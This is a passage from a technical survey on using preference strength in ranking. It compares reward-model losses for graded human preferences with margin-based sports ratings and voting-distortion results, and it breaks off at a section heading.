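If a developer wants to serve many users, how often an answer wins does not separate how many people prefer it from how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% and each gain 1 unit of welfare when the grant is left out, while the other 20% each lose 10. Answers that leave out the grant then win 80% of the comparisons but lower average welfare by 1.2 units.

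Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when all pairs are equally likely to come up, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their average chance of beating the alternatives. This is the Borda count, a voting rule, and it can differ from the order of average benefit. In an example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, three equally common types of user rate summaries of different lengths:

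| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Each user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. The medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so the reward model ranks it first even though it has the lowest average reward. More data would reduce the uncertainty in this ranking without correcting it. Shirali and colleagues show that anonymous comparisons can't identify the average reward when users differ, but that linking as few as two labels from the same user allows a partial correction.

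Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the result can get. They define distortion as the highest average utility a model could achieve divided by the average it does achieve, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the possible benefit. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user follows her own Bradley–Terry model, choosing x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Here β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

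(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with infinitely many users. The bound is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10.

An example with β = 5 and a large number of possible answers shows where the bound comes from. In it, 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 80% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but because the logistic curve flattens out, their choices are only about four times as far from 50–50. The majority is four times as large, so the two groups' preferences cancel and every pair of answers splits almost exactly evenly. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but nothing in the comparisons identifies it.

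This worst case gets worse as people choose more reliably, because people who nearly always choose the answer they prefer reveal less about how much they prefer it. When β is large, the distortion of standard RLHF is at least about twice the bound. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the bound by looking for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average.

The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially in β. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, re-examines that result for RLHF with clipped rewards, which limit extreme scores. Its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", so exponential distortion shouldn't be expected in every RLHF system.

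The welfare lost by using only win–loss data can be far smaller on real preferences than in the worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured welfare on held-out ratings. Nash learning gave the worst-served group a distortion of 1.28, meaning it got 78% of the benefit it could have had. A method that could serve different mixtures to different groups reduced the distortion to 1.08. Knowing which group a person belongs to can partly make up for not knowing how strongly they feel, because a group whose members share a favourite can be served well without measuring how strongly they prefer it.

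### What a little intensity adds

Voting theorists have also calculated how much the guarantee improves when voters give some information about how strongly they prefer one candidate to another. In one common model, voters and candidates are points in space, and a voter is worse off the farther she is from the winner. Distortion in this model is the voters' total distance from the winner divided by the lowest total for any candidate.

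Suppose half the voters stand where candidate Q does and the other half stand midway between P and Q, 1 unit from each. The voters in the middle are indifferent and happen to vote for P, so the vote is tied. If P wins, the average cost is 1.5, and if Q wins it is 0.5. The vote is also tied in the mirror image of this case, where P is the better candidate, so a rule that uses only the votes can't guarantee a distortion below 3.

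Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu (2019), in *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice*, add one bit per voter, which records whether her preferred candidate is closer to her by at least a chosen factor. In the example, only Q's supporters would report a strong preference, and Q would win. With two candidates and the best factor, about 2.4, the guarantee improves from 3 to 1.83. Knowing the exact strengths improves it only to 1.41, because they show how much closer one candidate is to each voter than the other, but not whether one voter's costs are larger than another's. Dividing each labeler's payments by their standard deviation doesn't show this either.

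With more candidates, a single mark helps less. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) studies ballots that rank all the candidates and mark strong preferences between neighbours in the ranking. *Voting with Preference Intensities* (Kahng, Latifian and Shah, 2023) introduced this format. Rankings alone can now guarantee a distortion of 3 for any number of candidates. If a strong preference means that one candidate is at most half as far from the voter as the next, Abbaszadeh and colleagues' formulas imply that no rule can guarantee a distortion below 2.88 with ten candidates. The guarantee can be much better when every voter has a strong preference near the top of her ranking. In some elections, ignoring the marks makes the winner's total distance from the voters at least 2.8 times as large.

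These improvements require voters to mark every strong preference truthfully. If marking is optional, the guarantee returns to 3, because everyone might leave the marks out.

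## Do margins predict future results better in sport?

Sports records can be used to test directly whether margins improve predictions. A statistician fits one model to the winners of a set of games and another to the scores of the same games, then checks which predicts more winners correctly in games not used to fit either model. The model fitted to scores usually does better, but the difference tends to be small, and in some leagues there is none.

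Forecasters used margins long before these tests. *An Empirical Study of Least Squares Ratings for USA Ultimate Frisbee* cites least squares predictions for football and basketball from 1977. At about the same time, the statistician David Harville built linear models of football scores in which a team's strength could change from season to season. In 1991 Hal Stern described National Football League (NFL) margins as following a bell curve around the betting market's predictions, and Everson later confirmed this. Massey's ratings followed in 1997. But even if a margin model predicts well, we can't tell whether the margins helped without fitting a win–loss model to the same games.

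### Tests on whole seasons

Wolfson and Koopmeiners compared a Bradley–Terry model with a linear margin model over seven to ten seasons in each of the four major US leagues. They fitted both models to a random sample of each season's games, ranging from one-eighth to seven-eighths of the season, and predicted the winners of the remaining games. They repeated this 100 times for each sample size.

In the NFL, the margin model did slightly better in most seasons, but in 2004 and 2008 there was no difference. In the National Basketball Association (NBA), margins added almost nothing, and in 2005–06 they made the predictions slightly worse. Baseball and ice hockey were hard to predict from either win–loss records or margins. The models never picked more than 58% of baseball winners, even after 140 games per team, or more than 60% of hockey winners. Always choosing the home team usually came within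 two or three percentage points of that.

Because the games were chosen at random, the models often used December results to predict October games. This fairly tests which record measures strength better, but it isn't forecasting, and it averages out any change in a team during the season.

The broadest comparison is *Ranking rankings* (Barrow, Drayer and colleagues, 2013), which tested eight ranking methods, each with win–loss data and with score differences. It covered 222 seasons: 112 of Major League Baseball, 56 of college football, 32 of the NBA and 22 of college basketball. Barrow and colleagues held out a twentieth of each season's games at a time and predicted them from the rest. The versions with score differences were usually more accurate in college football and college basketball, but Barrow and colleagues report no such general advantage for the NBA or baseball. In college football,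 least squares was one of the two methods that significantly outperformed the others.

A forecaster can also combine wins with the points each team scored, as Annis and Craig (2005) did in *Hybrid Paired Comparison Analysis*. Their model beat its competitors in simulations, including some in which its assumptions were wrong. They also applied it to two college football seasons, but to illustrate the model, not to test its predictions.

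### Adding margins to Elo ratings

Least squares fits a whole season at once. An Elo rating changes after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the chance of winning implied by the gap between the two ratings, and K scales the rating update. The simplest way to include the margin is to make K larger for bigger wins. *Predicting outcomes for games of skill* (Moreland and Superdock, 2018) reports that this method was used in ratings of national football teams and that FiveThirtyEight adapted it for the NFL and NBA.

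Favourites tend to win by more than they lose by, which biases ratings if K depends on the margin. Suppose a team's rating correctly gives it a 75% chance of beating an opponent, and it wins three of their four games. With K fixed at 20, each win adds 20 × 0.25 = 5 points and the loss subtracts 20 × 0.75 = 15, so the rating doesn't change. Now suppose K equals the margin, and the team wins by 12 each time and loses by 6. Each win adds 12 × 0.25 = 3 points and the loss subtracts 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. The team gains 4.5 points for winning exactly as often as its rating implies, and over a season a strong team's rating would drift too high.

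Comparing the actual margin with the margin the ratings predicted fixes this. In the example, the team wins by 7.5 on average. If the ratings predict that margin, each win beats the prediction by 4.5 and the loss falls short by 13.5, so the deviations cancel and the rating ends up unchanged.

Stephanie Kovalchik, a tennis statistician, uses this correction in *Player Ratings Tables Go Live!* (2019). Her update adds two terms to the old rating:

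K₁ × (margin − expected margin) + K₂ × (result − expected result)

The expected margin is proportional to the gap in ratings. A player who wins narrowly against a much weaker opponent can therefore lose points.

Kovalchik tested five measures of the margin on men's professional matches from 2016 to 2018. She scored the forecasts by log loss, where lower is better. Like the reward-model loss, it averages −log of the probability given to the actual result. Four of the five measures beat standard Elo. The difference in games won did well at every level of tournament, though the gains came mostly from the larger events.

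The exception was the difference in sets won. The winner of a best-of-three match wins either 2–0 or 2–1, so the set score adds little information to the result. Kovalchik found that using both counted the same evidence twice and made the forecasts overconfident.

Moreland and Superdock give each team a separate Elo rating for each points handicap, so they don't have to choose a formula for the margin. Under a 7-point handicap, a team counts as winning only if it finishes more than 7 points ahead. A strong team then gets credit for a large win only if it beats handicaps it was not already expected to beat. Together, the ratings give the chance of every possible margin, which ordinary Elo can't predict. Moreland and Superdock warn that the ratings are unreliable at extreme handicaps, where the handicapped team seldom wins. The ratings are most reliable near the handicap that makes the game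 even.

### G-Elo

Szczecinski (2022), in *G-Elo*, cuts the margin into a few ordered classes and gives each class a score between 0 and 1. For the English Premier League, one version has five classes: an away win by two or more goals, an away win by one, a draw, a home win by one, and a home win by two or more. The probability of class h is proportional to

10^(α_h + δ_h × (gap/scale + home advantage))

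Here α_h controls how common the class is, and δ_h controls how quickly it becomes more likely as the home team gets stronger. With two classes, the model is Bradley–Terry. The update has the same form as Elo's, but it replaces the result with the class score and the expected result with the model's predicted average score.

Szczecinski finds the scores from past results by treating home advantage as a small boost in strength. In 1,900 Premier League matches, home teams won by two or more goals 1.95 times as often as away teams, but by exactly one goal only 1.46 times as often. On a log scale, the effect of home advantage on one-goal wins is 57% of its effect on larger wins. A one-goal home win therefore scores 0.78, which is 57% of the way from a draw (0.5) to a larger home win (1). The five scores, from the heaviest home defeats to the largest home wins, are 0, 0.22, 0.5, 0.78 and 1.

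Xu and colleagues' proof that discarding the size of each preference can improve a ranking assumes that, once the winner is known, the size of the win is unrelated to the gap in strength. To the extent that home advantage acts like extra strength, this assumption fails in both soccer and the NFL, because a larger share of home wins than away wins were by a wide margin. In soccer, 53% of home wins were by two goals or more, compared with 46% of away wins. In the NFL, 46% of home wins were by more than 10 points, compared with 39% of away wins.

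Szczecinski's step size for this version is 40 points on a rating scale of 400. If the two teams have equal ratings, home advantage gives the home team an expected score of 0.58. A one-goal home win then adds 40 × (0.78 − 0.58) = 8 points to the home team's rating and subtracts 8 from the visitors' rating. If the home team starts 200 points ahead, it has a 76% chance of winning and an expected score of 0.80.

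| Result for the home team | Class score | Change, equal ratings | Change, home team 200 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins by two or more | 1.00 | +17 | +8 |
| Wins by one | 0.78 | +8 | −1 |
| Draws | 0.50 | −3 | −12 |
| Loses by one | 0.22 | −14 | −23 |
| Loses by two or more | 0.00 | −23 | −32 |

A strong favourite that wins by one goal loses a rating point, because the model predicted a slightly larger margin. In ordinary Elo, a win can never lower a team's rating.

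Szczecinski used five seasons to set the scores and step sizes, then tested the ratings on the second half of each of the next five. The most detailed versions had seven classes. They separated wins by one goal, two goals, and three or more in the Premier League, and wins by up to 5 points, 6 to 10, and more than 10 in the NFL.

| League and record | Correct predictions | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
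| Premier League: win, draw or loss | 54.4% | 0.974 |
| Premier League: seven classes | 53.9% | 0.968 |
| NFL: win, draw or loss | 63.8% | 0.630 |
| NFL: seven classes | 66.6% | 0.622 |

In the NFL, using margins gave 18 more correct predictions in 640 games than using wins and losses alone. In the Premier League it gave five fewer in 950, although the predicted probabilities improved slightly. NFL forecasts based only on the overall frequencies of home wins, draws and away wins had a log loss of 0.688. Using wins and losses reduced this by 0.058, and using margins reduced it by a further 0.008.

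Other comparisons in soccer don't isolate the effect of goal margins as well. Lasek et al. (2013) found that a version of Elo predicted national-team matches better than the official ranking of FIFA, the sport's governing body, but the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the better predictions to goal margins.

### Why an informative margin changes few predictions

Gains this small are close to what the theory predicts, even though one margin in an even match carries about as much information as 1.6 win–loss results. The percentage of winners picked is not very sensitive to better estimates of team strength, because a better estimate changes a prediction only if it reverses the order of two teams. That happens mostly when the teams are closely matched, and then either pick is almost equally likely to be right.

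To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a league's team strengths have a standard deviation of 6 points and each game has the usual 13 points of noise. A forecaster picks the winner with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the estimated gap in strength and the actual margin. Even someone who knew every team's strength exactly would be right only 68.4% of the time. The table assumes that a win–loss result gives 64% of the information in a margin and, to keep the calculation simple, that the forecaster knows the strength of each past opponent.

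| Past games per team | Correct using wins | Correct using margins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 64.9% | 66.0% |
| 82 | 67.5% | 67.8% |

After 16 games, using margins raises prediction accuracy by one percentage point. Over 256 games, the length of an NFL season in these studies, the two methods would pick different winners in about 28 games, and the margin method would be right in only two or three more of those than the win–loss method. By luck alone, the win–loss method would do at least as well in roughly three seasons out of ten, so it is not surprising that Wolfson and Koopmeiners found no difference in two NFL seasons. Szczecinski's gain of 2.8 points is about twice what this calculation suggests for the second half of a season, so some of it may also be luck.

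Log loss is more sensitive than the number of correct picks because it improves when a forecast moves from 60% to 65% on a team that wins, even though the pick is the same. The Premier League probabilities could therefore improve while the number of correct picks fell.

The bottom row of the table shows that after 82 games, wins alone are nearly enough to order the teams, and no method could gain more than a percentage point. Wolfson and Koopmeiners found that accuracy in the NBA stopped rising after about 25 to 30 games, and that models fitted to three-quarters of a season did no better than models fitted to one-quarter.

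Some of the points in a margin are also weak evidence of a team's strength. Once a game is decided, a coach may rest the best players or try to use up the clock. Feldman (2026), in *The Science and Mythology of Sports Rankings*, warns that this "garbage time" adds noise, which is a separate problem from teams running up the score on purpose. In ice hockey, a team losing near the end often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, and the leaders may then score into the empty net. This sensible gamble can turn a one-goal loss into a two-goal loss. Szczecinski suggests moving such results back into the class for narrow wins.

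Broad classes remove much of this noise without anyone having to inspect the games. With a single cut at 10 points, G-Elo treats NFL wins by 24 and 45 alike, so late scoring in a rout has no effect on the rating. In Szczecinski's test, this cut gave a log loss of 0.622, the same as seven classes, which suggests that most of the useful information is in whether a win was close. A cut at 15 points did equally well, while a cut at 5 points did slightly worse, at 0.626. These results roughly agree with theory, which puts the best single cut between narrow and large wins at about 13 points for normal margins with 13 points of noise.

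### Where margins help most

Basketball gives the clearest evidence that the schedule matters. Margins added virtually nothing in the NBA but usually helped in college basketball, although the game is much the same. Each of the NBA's 30 teams plays 82 games. Feldman lists 365 men's college teams in the top division, each playing 31 or 32 games, so a team meets fewer than a tenth of its possible opponents. Most pairs of college teams can be compared only through chains of other results. Each link adds error, and margins reduce that error. Feldman argues that margins are often less necessary within a conference where every team plays every other.

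Football seasons are shorter still. Wolfson and Koopmeiners estimate that an NFL game is about four times as informative as an NBA game, but they average the accuracy gained over the whole season, and the later NBA games add almost nothing. By the same method, the first 20 or so NBA games add about 0.9 percentage points of accuracy each, compared with 1.4 for each of 14 NFL games. Much of the apparent difference between the sports therefore comes from the number of games they play.

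College lacrosse teams play only 15 to 17 games, and people in the sport are now arguing over whether rankings should use goal differences. *Comparing Powerwise (PWR) and the NCAA Power Index (NPI)* (2026) compares a ranking that uses them with one that uses only wins and losses. The win–loss ranking has to delete some victories over weak teams, because counting them would lower the winner's rating. The ranking with goal differences can keep those games, since a decisive win shows that the team played as a strong team should. The paper argues from three cases that leaving out goal differences explains most of the disagreement between the rankings, especially in the middle of the table. But neither ranking is meant to predict results, and three cases can't show which would predict them better.

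High scoring helps too, though the NBA shows that it isn't enough. Wolfson and Koopmeiners suggest that basketball results reflect strength well because luck evens out over many baskets, while a deflection can decide a hockey game. Low scores also leave fewer possible margins. Soccer has less to gain from margins because draws already identify the closest matches. If goal differences behave like a normally distributed margin sorted into classes, the Premier League's record of wins, draws and losses keeps about 77% of the information in an even match, and Szczecinski's five classes raise that to 90%. In the NFL, where draws are very rare, splitting wins and losses at a 10-point margin raises it from 64% to 87%.

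Margins add more information to win–loss results when teams are unevenly matched. Feldman puts the average margin in top-division college football at 19 points. Evenly matched teams with 13 points of noise would have an average margin of only about 10, so the typical gap in strength between opponents is around 20 points if college games are no noisier than NFL games. At that gap, the win–loss result keeps only about a quarter of the information in the margin, and the rest can help to rank two unbeaten teams that have never met.

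## How is preference strength put into reward-model training?

A linear model can use a points margin directly, but a grade such as "much better" has no numerical value. To train a reward model on such grades, a developer must decide what reward gap each grade implies or how strongly it should affect the updates to the model's weights. Most developers have done this by modifying the usual loss on the reward gap, −log σ(gap).

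The modified losses are easiest to compare by their push, meaning how fast the loss falls as the gap between the two answers' scores widens. A negative push brings the scores closer together. For the plain loss, the push is 1 − σ(gap), the probability the model gives to the rejected answer. It is 0.5 when the two answers score equally, 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. It never reaches zero, so if annotators always agree about a pair, more training always widens its gap.

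### Margins and weights

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes a four-grade scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Meta's researchers subtracted a margin m from the gap, with a larger m for stronger preferences:

−log σ(gap − m)

The margins tried for the four grades were 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a milder set of 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0. The push is σ(m − gap), the plain curve moved m units to the right. This loss still widens gaps that already exceed m, whereas the hinge loss, max(0, m − gap), stops at m. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) tested the hinge loss among several alternatives to the plain loss.

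Lambert notes that if annotators rate each answer separately, the difference between the ratings can serve as the margin m, so ratings of 5 and 2 would give a margin of 3. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) also multiplies m by a scaling coefficient, which the developer has to choose because reward scores have no natural unit.

Margins stretch the reward scale most when annotators disagree. Suppose 55% of them prefer answer x, 45% prefer y, and everyone calls the difference "much better". The plain loss is minimized when the rewards for x and y differ by 0.2, but a margin of 3 raises that gap to about 1.55. This may help explain why Meta's researchers found that margins split the reward scores into two clusters, and that larger margins split them further. They warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin from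 Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the models scaled up.

Wang and colleagues put the strength outside the logarithm instead:

−m log σ(gap)

Here m is 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" pair has the same effect as if it appeared three times in the data. If annotators always agree about a pair, the weight changes only how fast the gap grows. If they disagree, it also changes the final gap. Suppose 60% of annotators find x slightly better and 40% find y much better. The plain loss puts x ahead by 0.41. The scaled loss counts 0.6 for x and 1.2 for y, and puts y ahead by 0.69. This is much like ranking by total grades instead of wins, so Xu and colleagues' objection applies here too. If the size of a grade is unrelated to the true gap, the weights add only noise.

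Wang and colleagues argue that the margin loss is too harsh on pairs the model already ranks correctly. For a "much better" pair at a gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94, and they suggest that such a high value could move the model away from a correct prediction. But training depends on the slope of the loss rather than its value, and the slopes here are similar, at 0.88 and 0.81. Both losses widen the gap. They differ more on bad mistakes. If the model scores the rejected answer 3 points higher, the slope is 1.00 for the margin loss and 2.86 for the scaled loss. Wang and colleagues expect this larger correction to make training more robust because annotators seldom pick the wrong side when one answer is much better, although scaling counts the error three times when they do.

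### Soft labels and fixed targets

A soft label replaces "x won" with a probability p that x is better:

−p log σ(gap) − (1 − p) log σ(−gap)

When the label is a probability p that one response is better, training pushes the reward gap between the two responses in proportion to p − σ(gap), which is zero when the gap equals log(p/(1 − p)). *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as typical values of p for four grades of preference strength. The corresponding target gaps are 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6, and training shrinks any wider gap back towards its target.

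*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines the label as an estimate of the true preference probability, such as the share of several annotators who chose x. Under this definition, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry likelihood of the annotators' votes. Turning one annotator's grade into a probability requires assuming that stronger preferences are more widely shared, which Whitfill and Slocum's spelling example shows is not always true.

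Afsharrad and colleagues trace this use of grades to Apple's 2024 report on its language models. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a similar preference loss for the next version, with grades of single responses as a regulariser. *GRAM* (2025) trains a reward model with label smoothing, which gives every pair the same soft label. This limits the reward gaps without using any information about preference strength. With a label of 0.9, for example, the target gap is 2.2 for every pair.

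Regression sets the target directly:

½(gap − m)²

Least squares fits the reward gap between two answers to a target margin m, so the push on the gap during training is m − gap. The same method is used in sport to rate teams from score margins. It assumes that the numbers assigned to preference grades are real distances and that the noise around them is normal, with the same spread for every pair. Whitfill and Slocum's CDPO uses stated payments as targets, while *Skywork-Reward* tested a version with a preset margin as the target.

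Wang and colleagues also train regression models on separate ratings of each answer, from 0 to 4. These models' scores can be interpreted on their own, since 4 means a perfectly helpful answer. By contrast, scores from the team's best Bradley–Terry model ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench and could be compared only with scores for other answers to the same prompt. But separate ratings miss small differences. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

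*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also applies the rating scale to single answers, but its model predicts a probability for each possible rating. The probability that one answer beats another is then the probability that it gets the higher rating.

### One example under every loss

The table gives the push for each loss. "Much better" and "slightly better" get margins, weights and regression targets of 3 and 1, and soft labels of 0.95 and 0.75, respectively. The last row is the ordered logit, a threshold model derived below, with thresholds at 0, 1.5 and 3.

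| Loss | "Much better", gap −3 | "Much better", gap 1 | "Much better", gap 4 | "Slightly better", gap 1 | "Slightly better", gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Margin | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Scaled | 2.86 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Soft label | 0.90 | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Regression | 6.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −3.00 |
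| Ordered logit | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.91 |

The ratio of gradient sizes between preference grades matters more than their absolute sizes, because common optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel out the overall scale. At a reward gap of 1, a "much better" pair produces a gradient 1.8 times as large as a "slightly better" pair under the margin loss and 3 times as large under the scaled loss. Under soft labels the ratio is more than 11, because the "slightly better" pair has almost reached its target.

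At a reward gap of 4, the margin loss still pushes the two responses in a "much better" pair apart as hard as the plain loss does at a gap of 1. It therefore produces a wide reward scale, on which a strong preference can mean a large difference in reward during reinforcement learning. The scaled loss has almost stopped pushing at a gap of 4, so any further widening of its reward scale comes mostly from pairs that the model found hard to rank or that annotators disagreed about.

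With soft labels, a gap of 4 is too wide even for "much better", so the loss narrows it toward the target of about 2.9. This keeps the scale compact, but it treats the top grade as a fixed distance, when annotators use it for anything from a clear win to an overwhelming one. Suppose x is much better than y, and y is much better than z. If both gaps reach their target, x leads z by about 5.9. An annotator would presumably call x much better than z as well, but the target for that gap is also 2.9, so the three targets conflict. Regression has the same problem, and its correction grows with the distance from the target.

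### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

Ordinal regression starts from a model of how people choose grades. Suppose an annotator perceives the true gap with random error that follows the logistic distribution, as in Bradley–Terry. She says "slightly better" if the perceived gap is between 0 and a threshold c₁, "better" if it is between c₁ and c₂, and "much better" if it is above c₂. Negative gaps give the same grades in favor of the other answer.

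The perceived gap exceeds a threshold c with probability σ(gap − c). The probability of a grade whose interval runs from a to b is therefore

σ(gap − a) − σ(gap − b)

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. Statisticians call this model the ordered logit. If zero is the only threshold, it reduces to Bradley–Terry. The push works out at

1 − σ(gap − a) − σ(gap − b)

which is zero at the midpoint of the interval. With thresholds at 0, 1.5 and 3, a "slightly better" pair has a target gap of 0.75. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so its loss is −log σ(gap − 3), exactly the margin loss with m = 3. For the weaker grades, the margin loss lacks the upper limit that the ordered logit provides.

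Afsharrad and colleagues train the thresholds together with the reward model. They object that the margin and scaled losses don't correspond to any model of how people choose grades. A short check confirms this for forced choices. If the margin loss were minus the log-probability of a grade, the probabilities of all possible grades would sum to 1. With Llama 2's larger margins and four grades for each answer, they sum to 1.87 at a gap of 0 and 3.57 at a gap of 4. Multiplying each term by a constant can't fix this, because the constants for each answer's four grades would have to sum to 1 to give the right total at very large gaps, and the total at a gap of 0 would then be below 1 unless every margin were zero. The scaled loss with weights of 1, 2 and 3 fails the same check. Such losses can still train a good reward model, but the developer has to choose m by trial and error.

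The statistical model that Afsharrad and colleagues use to train reward models on graded preferences is much older than their work, though they call their framework the first principled one for this task. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, credits Alan Agresti with adapting the model to graded comparisons in 1992 and cites a five-grade model for taste tests of drinks. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) covers a version with two grades on each side and no tie. Szczecinski lists sports studies going back to 1994 that fit threshold models to ordered match results. Using a neural network to compute the strengths from text is newer.

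The model also behaves the same way in both fields. In the table, a "slightly better" pair at a gap of 1 has a push of −0.11, so the chosen answer loses some of its lead. Similarly, a strong favourite in G-Elo loses rating points for a narrow win. *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) notes the same effect.

Afsharrad and colleagues also try an "all-threshold" loss, which adds a penalty for each threshold the gap is on the wrong side of. This is similar to Moreland and Superdock's rating of teams at every handicap. The printed formula for the all-threshold loss assigns the same loss to a tie and to a slight preference for the first-listed answer, apparently because of an indexing mistake.

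### Why the thresholds need a penalty

If the reward model places every training pair in its correct interval, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 improves the fit. For example, if a "slightly better" pair has a gap of 0.75 in an interval from 0 to 1.5, the model gives the correct grade a probability of 0.36. Doubling the gap and the thresholds raises this to 0.64, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.999, even though the pair is still in the same interval. The loss keeps falling towards zero as the multiplier grows, so there is no finite best solution, just as in Bradley–Terry when a team is unbeaten.

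Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. This penalty also limits the reward scale, because once the thresholds stop growing, larger scores would push the "slightly better" and "better" pairs out of their intervals. It sets no strict limit on the score gap for "much better" pairs, but the gradient that widens this gap shrinks as the gap grows.

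In experiments by Afsharrad and colleagues, thresholds and rewards grew throughout training without the penalty. With the penalty at λ = 1, the thresholds settled within 100,000 steps, while at λ = 0.1 they moved in sudden jumps. The researchers excluded models saved during those jumps because those models' reward predictions were unreliable. The data determine much of the spacing between grades, but the developer must choose λ, which affects the overall scale.

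### Symmetric judgements

Swapping the two answers changes the gap from s to −s and the label from "x is much better" to "y is much better". If annotators judge both orders alike, the first label must be as likely before the swap as the second is after it. Let c be the threshold for x being much better and c′ the threshold, normally negative, for y being much better. The perceived gap is above c with probability σ(s − c) before the swap, and below c′ with probability σ(s + c′) after it. These probabilities are equal for every s only if c′ = −c. The same argument applies to the other grades, so symmetry halves the number of thresholds to learn.

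Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that loss aversion or negativity bias could make real thresholds asymmetric, since people may endorse and criticise answers differently. But strongly preferring x to y is the same judgement as strongly rejecting y in favour of x, so the thresholds can be asymmetric only if the order of the answers matters, for instance because annotators favour whichever answer they read last. If order gives one position the same advantage in every comparison, it shifts all the thresholds by the same amount, as home advantage does in sport.

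Thresholds can also vary from person to person. Cattelan describes models that allow this, for people who use only some of the available grades.

### Ties

A tie is an extra interval around zero, from −α to α. With no other grades, this is Rao and Kupper's 1967 model. *Modeling outcomes of soccer matches* (2018) uses the same kind of interval for draws, and *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) applies it to DPO. A win then has the loss −log σ(gap − α), so a margin loss does correspond to a model of choice if every win has the same margin and ties are possible. For a tied pair, the loss pulls the two scores together, and its gradient is zero when they are equal.

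When 303 Vienna students in Cattelan's data compared London and Paris as places to study, 61% preferred London, 30% preferred Paris and 9% had no preference. A threshold model with normal noise, fitted to comparisons of six universities, predicts 61%, 28% and 11%.

If annotators can't report ties and choose at random instead, the estimated reward gaps are too small. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses this case. With α = 1, for example, Bradley–Terry would estimate a true gap of 2 as 1.67 and a gap of 0.5 as 0.40. The error is small when ties are rare. In Cattelan's data, about 11% of the answers were ties, and counting each tie as half a win for both universities barely changed the estimates.

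Leaving out the ties causes the opposite error in the Rao–Kupper model, where a true gap of 2 is estimated as 2.74. It causes no such error in Davidson's 1970 model, which *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compares with Rao and Kupper's. Ties are most common between equals in both models, but in Davidson's the ratio of wins to losses depends only on the gap, so Bradley–Terry fits the remaining comparisons correctly.

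The meaning of a tie label also matters. HelpSteer2's zeros mostly mark pairs on which annotators disagreed, and Wang and colleagues had 6,766 training pairs without them. Afsharrad and colleagues report 8,677 training pairs, about as many as there would be with the zeros included. If the zeros were included, their model would treat disagreement between annotators as a judgement that the answers are about equal.

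### Dropping pairs that are nearly equal

The simplest way to use preference strength is to drop the pairs with the weakest grade and train on the rest with the plain loss. This is equivalent to using the scaled loss with a weight of 0 for the dropped pairs and 1 for all others. The method needs no margins or thresholds, and annotators only have to mark which comparisons were close.

Labels for weak preferences are often little better than random. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with 81% of its annotators' "significantly better" choices but only 55% of the "negligibly better" ones. The model can also learn a tie-breaking rule from weak labels. HelpSteer2's guidelines favour the shorter answer in apparent ties, so some "slightly better" labels reflect only a difference in length.

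A near-tie is evidence that two answers deserve similar scores, so dropping it from training removes a constraint on the gap between their scores. As Llama 2's chat models improved, annotators marked a growing share of new comparisons "negligibly better" or "unsure", so a fixed filter would have discarded more and more of the data. Keeping these pairs as ties, or giving them a soft label near 0.5, would preserve the evidence that the answers are close.

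## Do graded labels produce better reward models?

In the best-matched tests, training on grades instead of win–loss labels raised a reward model's accuracy by zero to about 1.5 percentage points. How developers used the grades mattered as much as whether they used them. Meta used grades to set margins for Llama 2 and to filter training data for Llama 3.

### From margins to filtering

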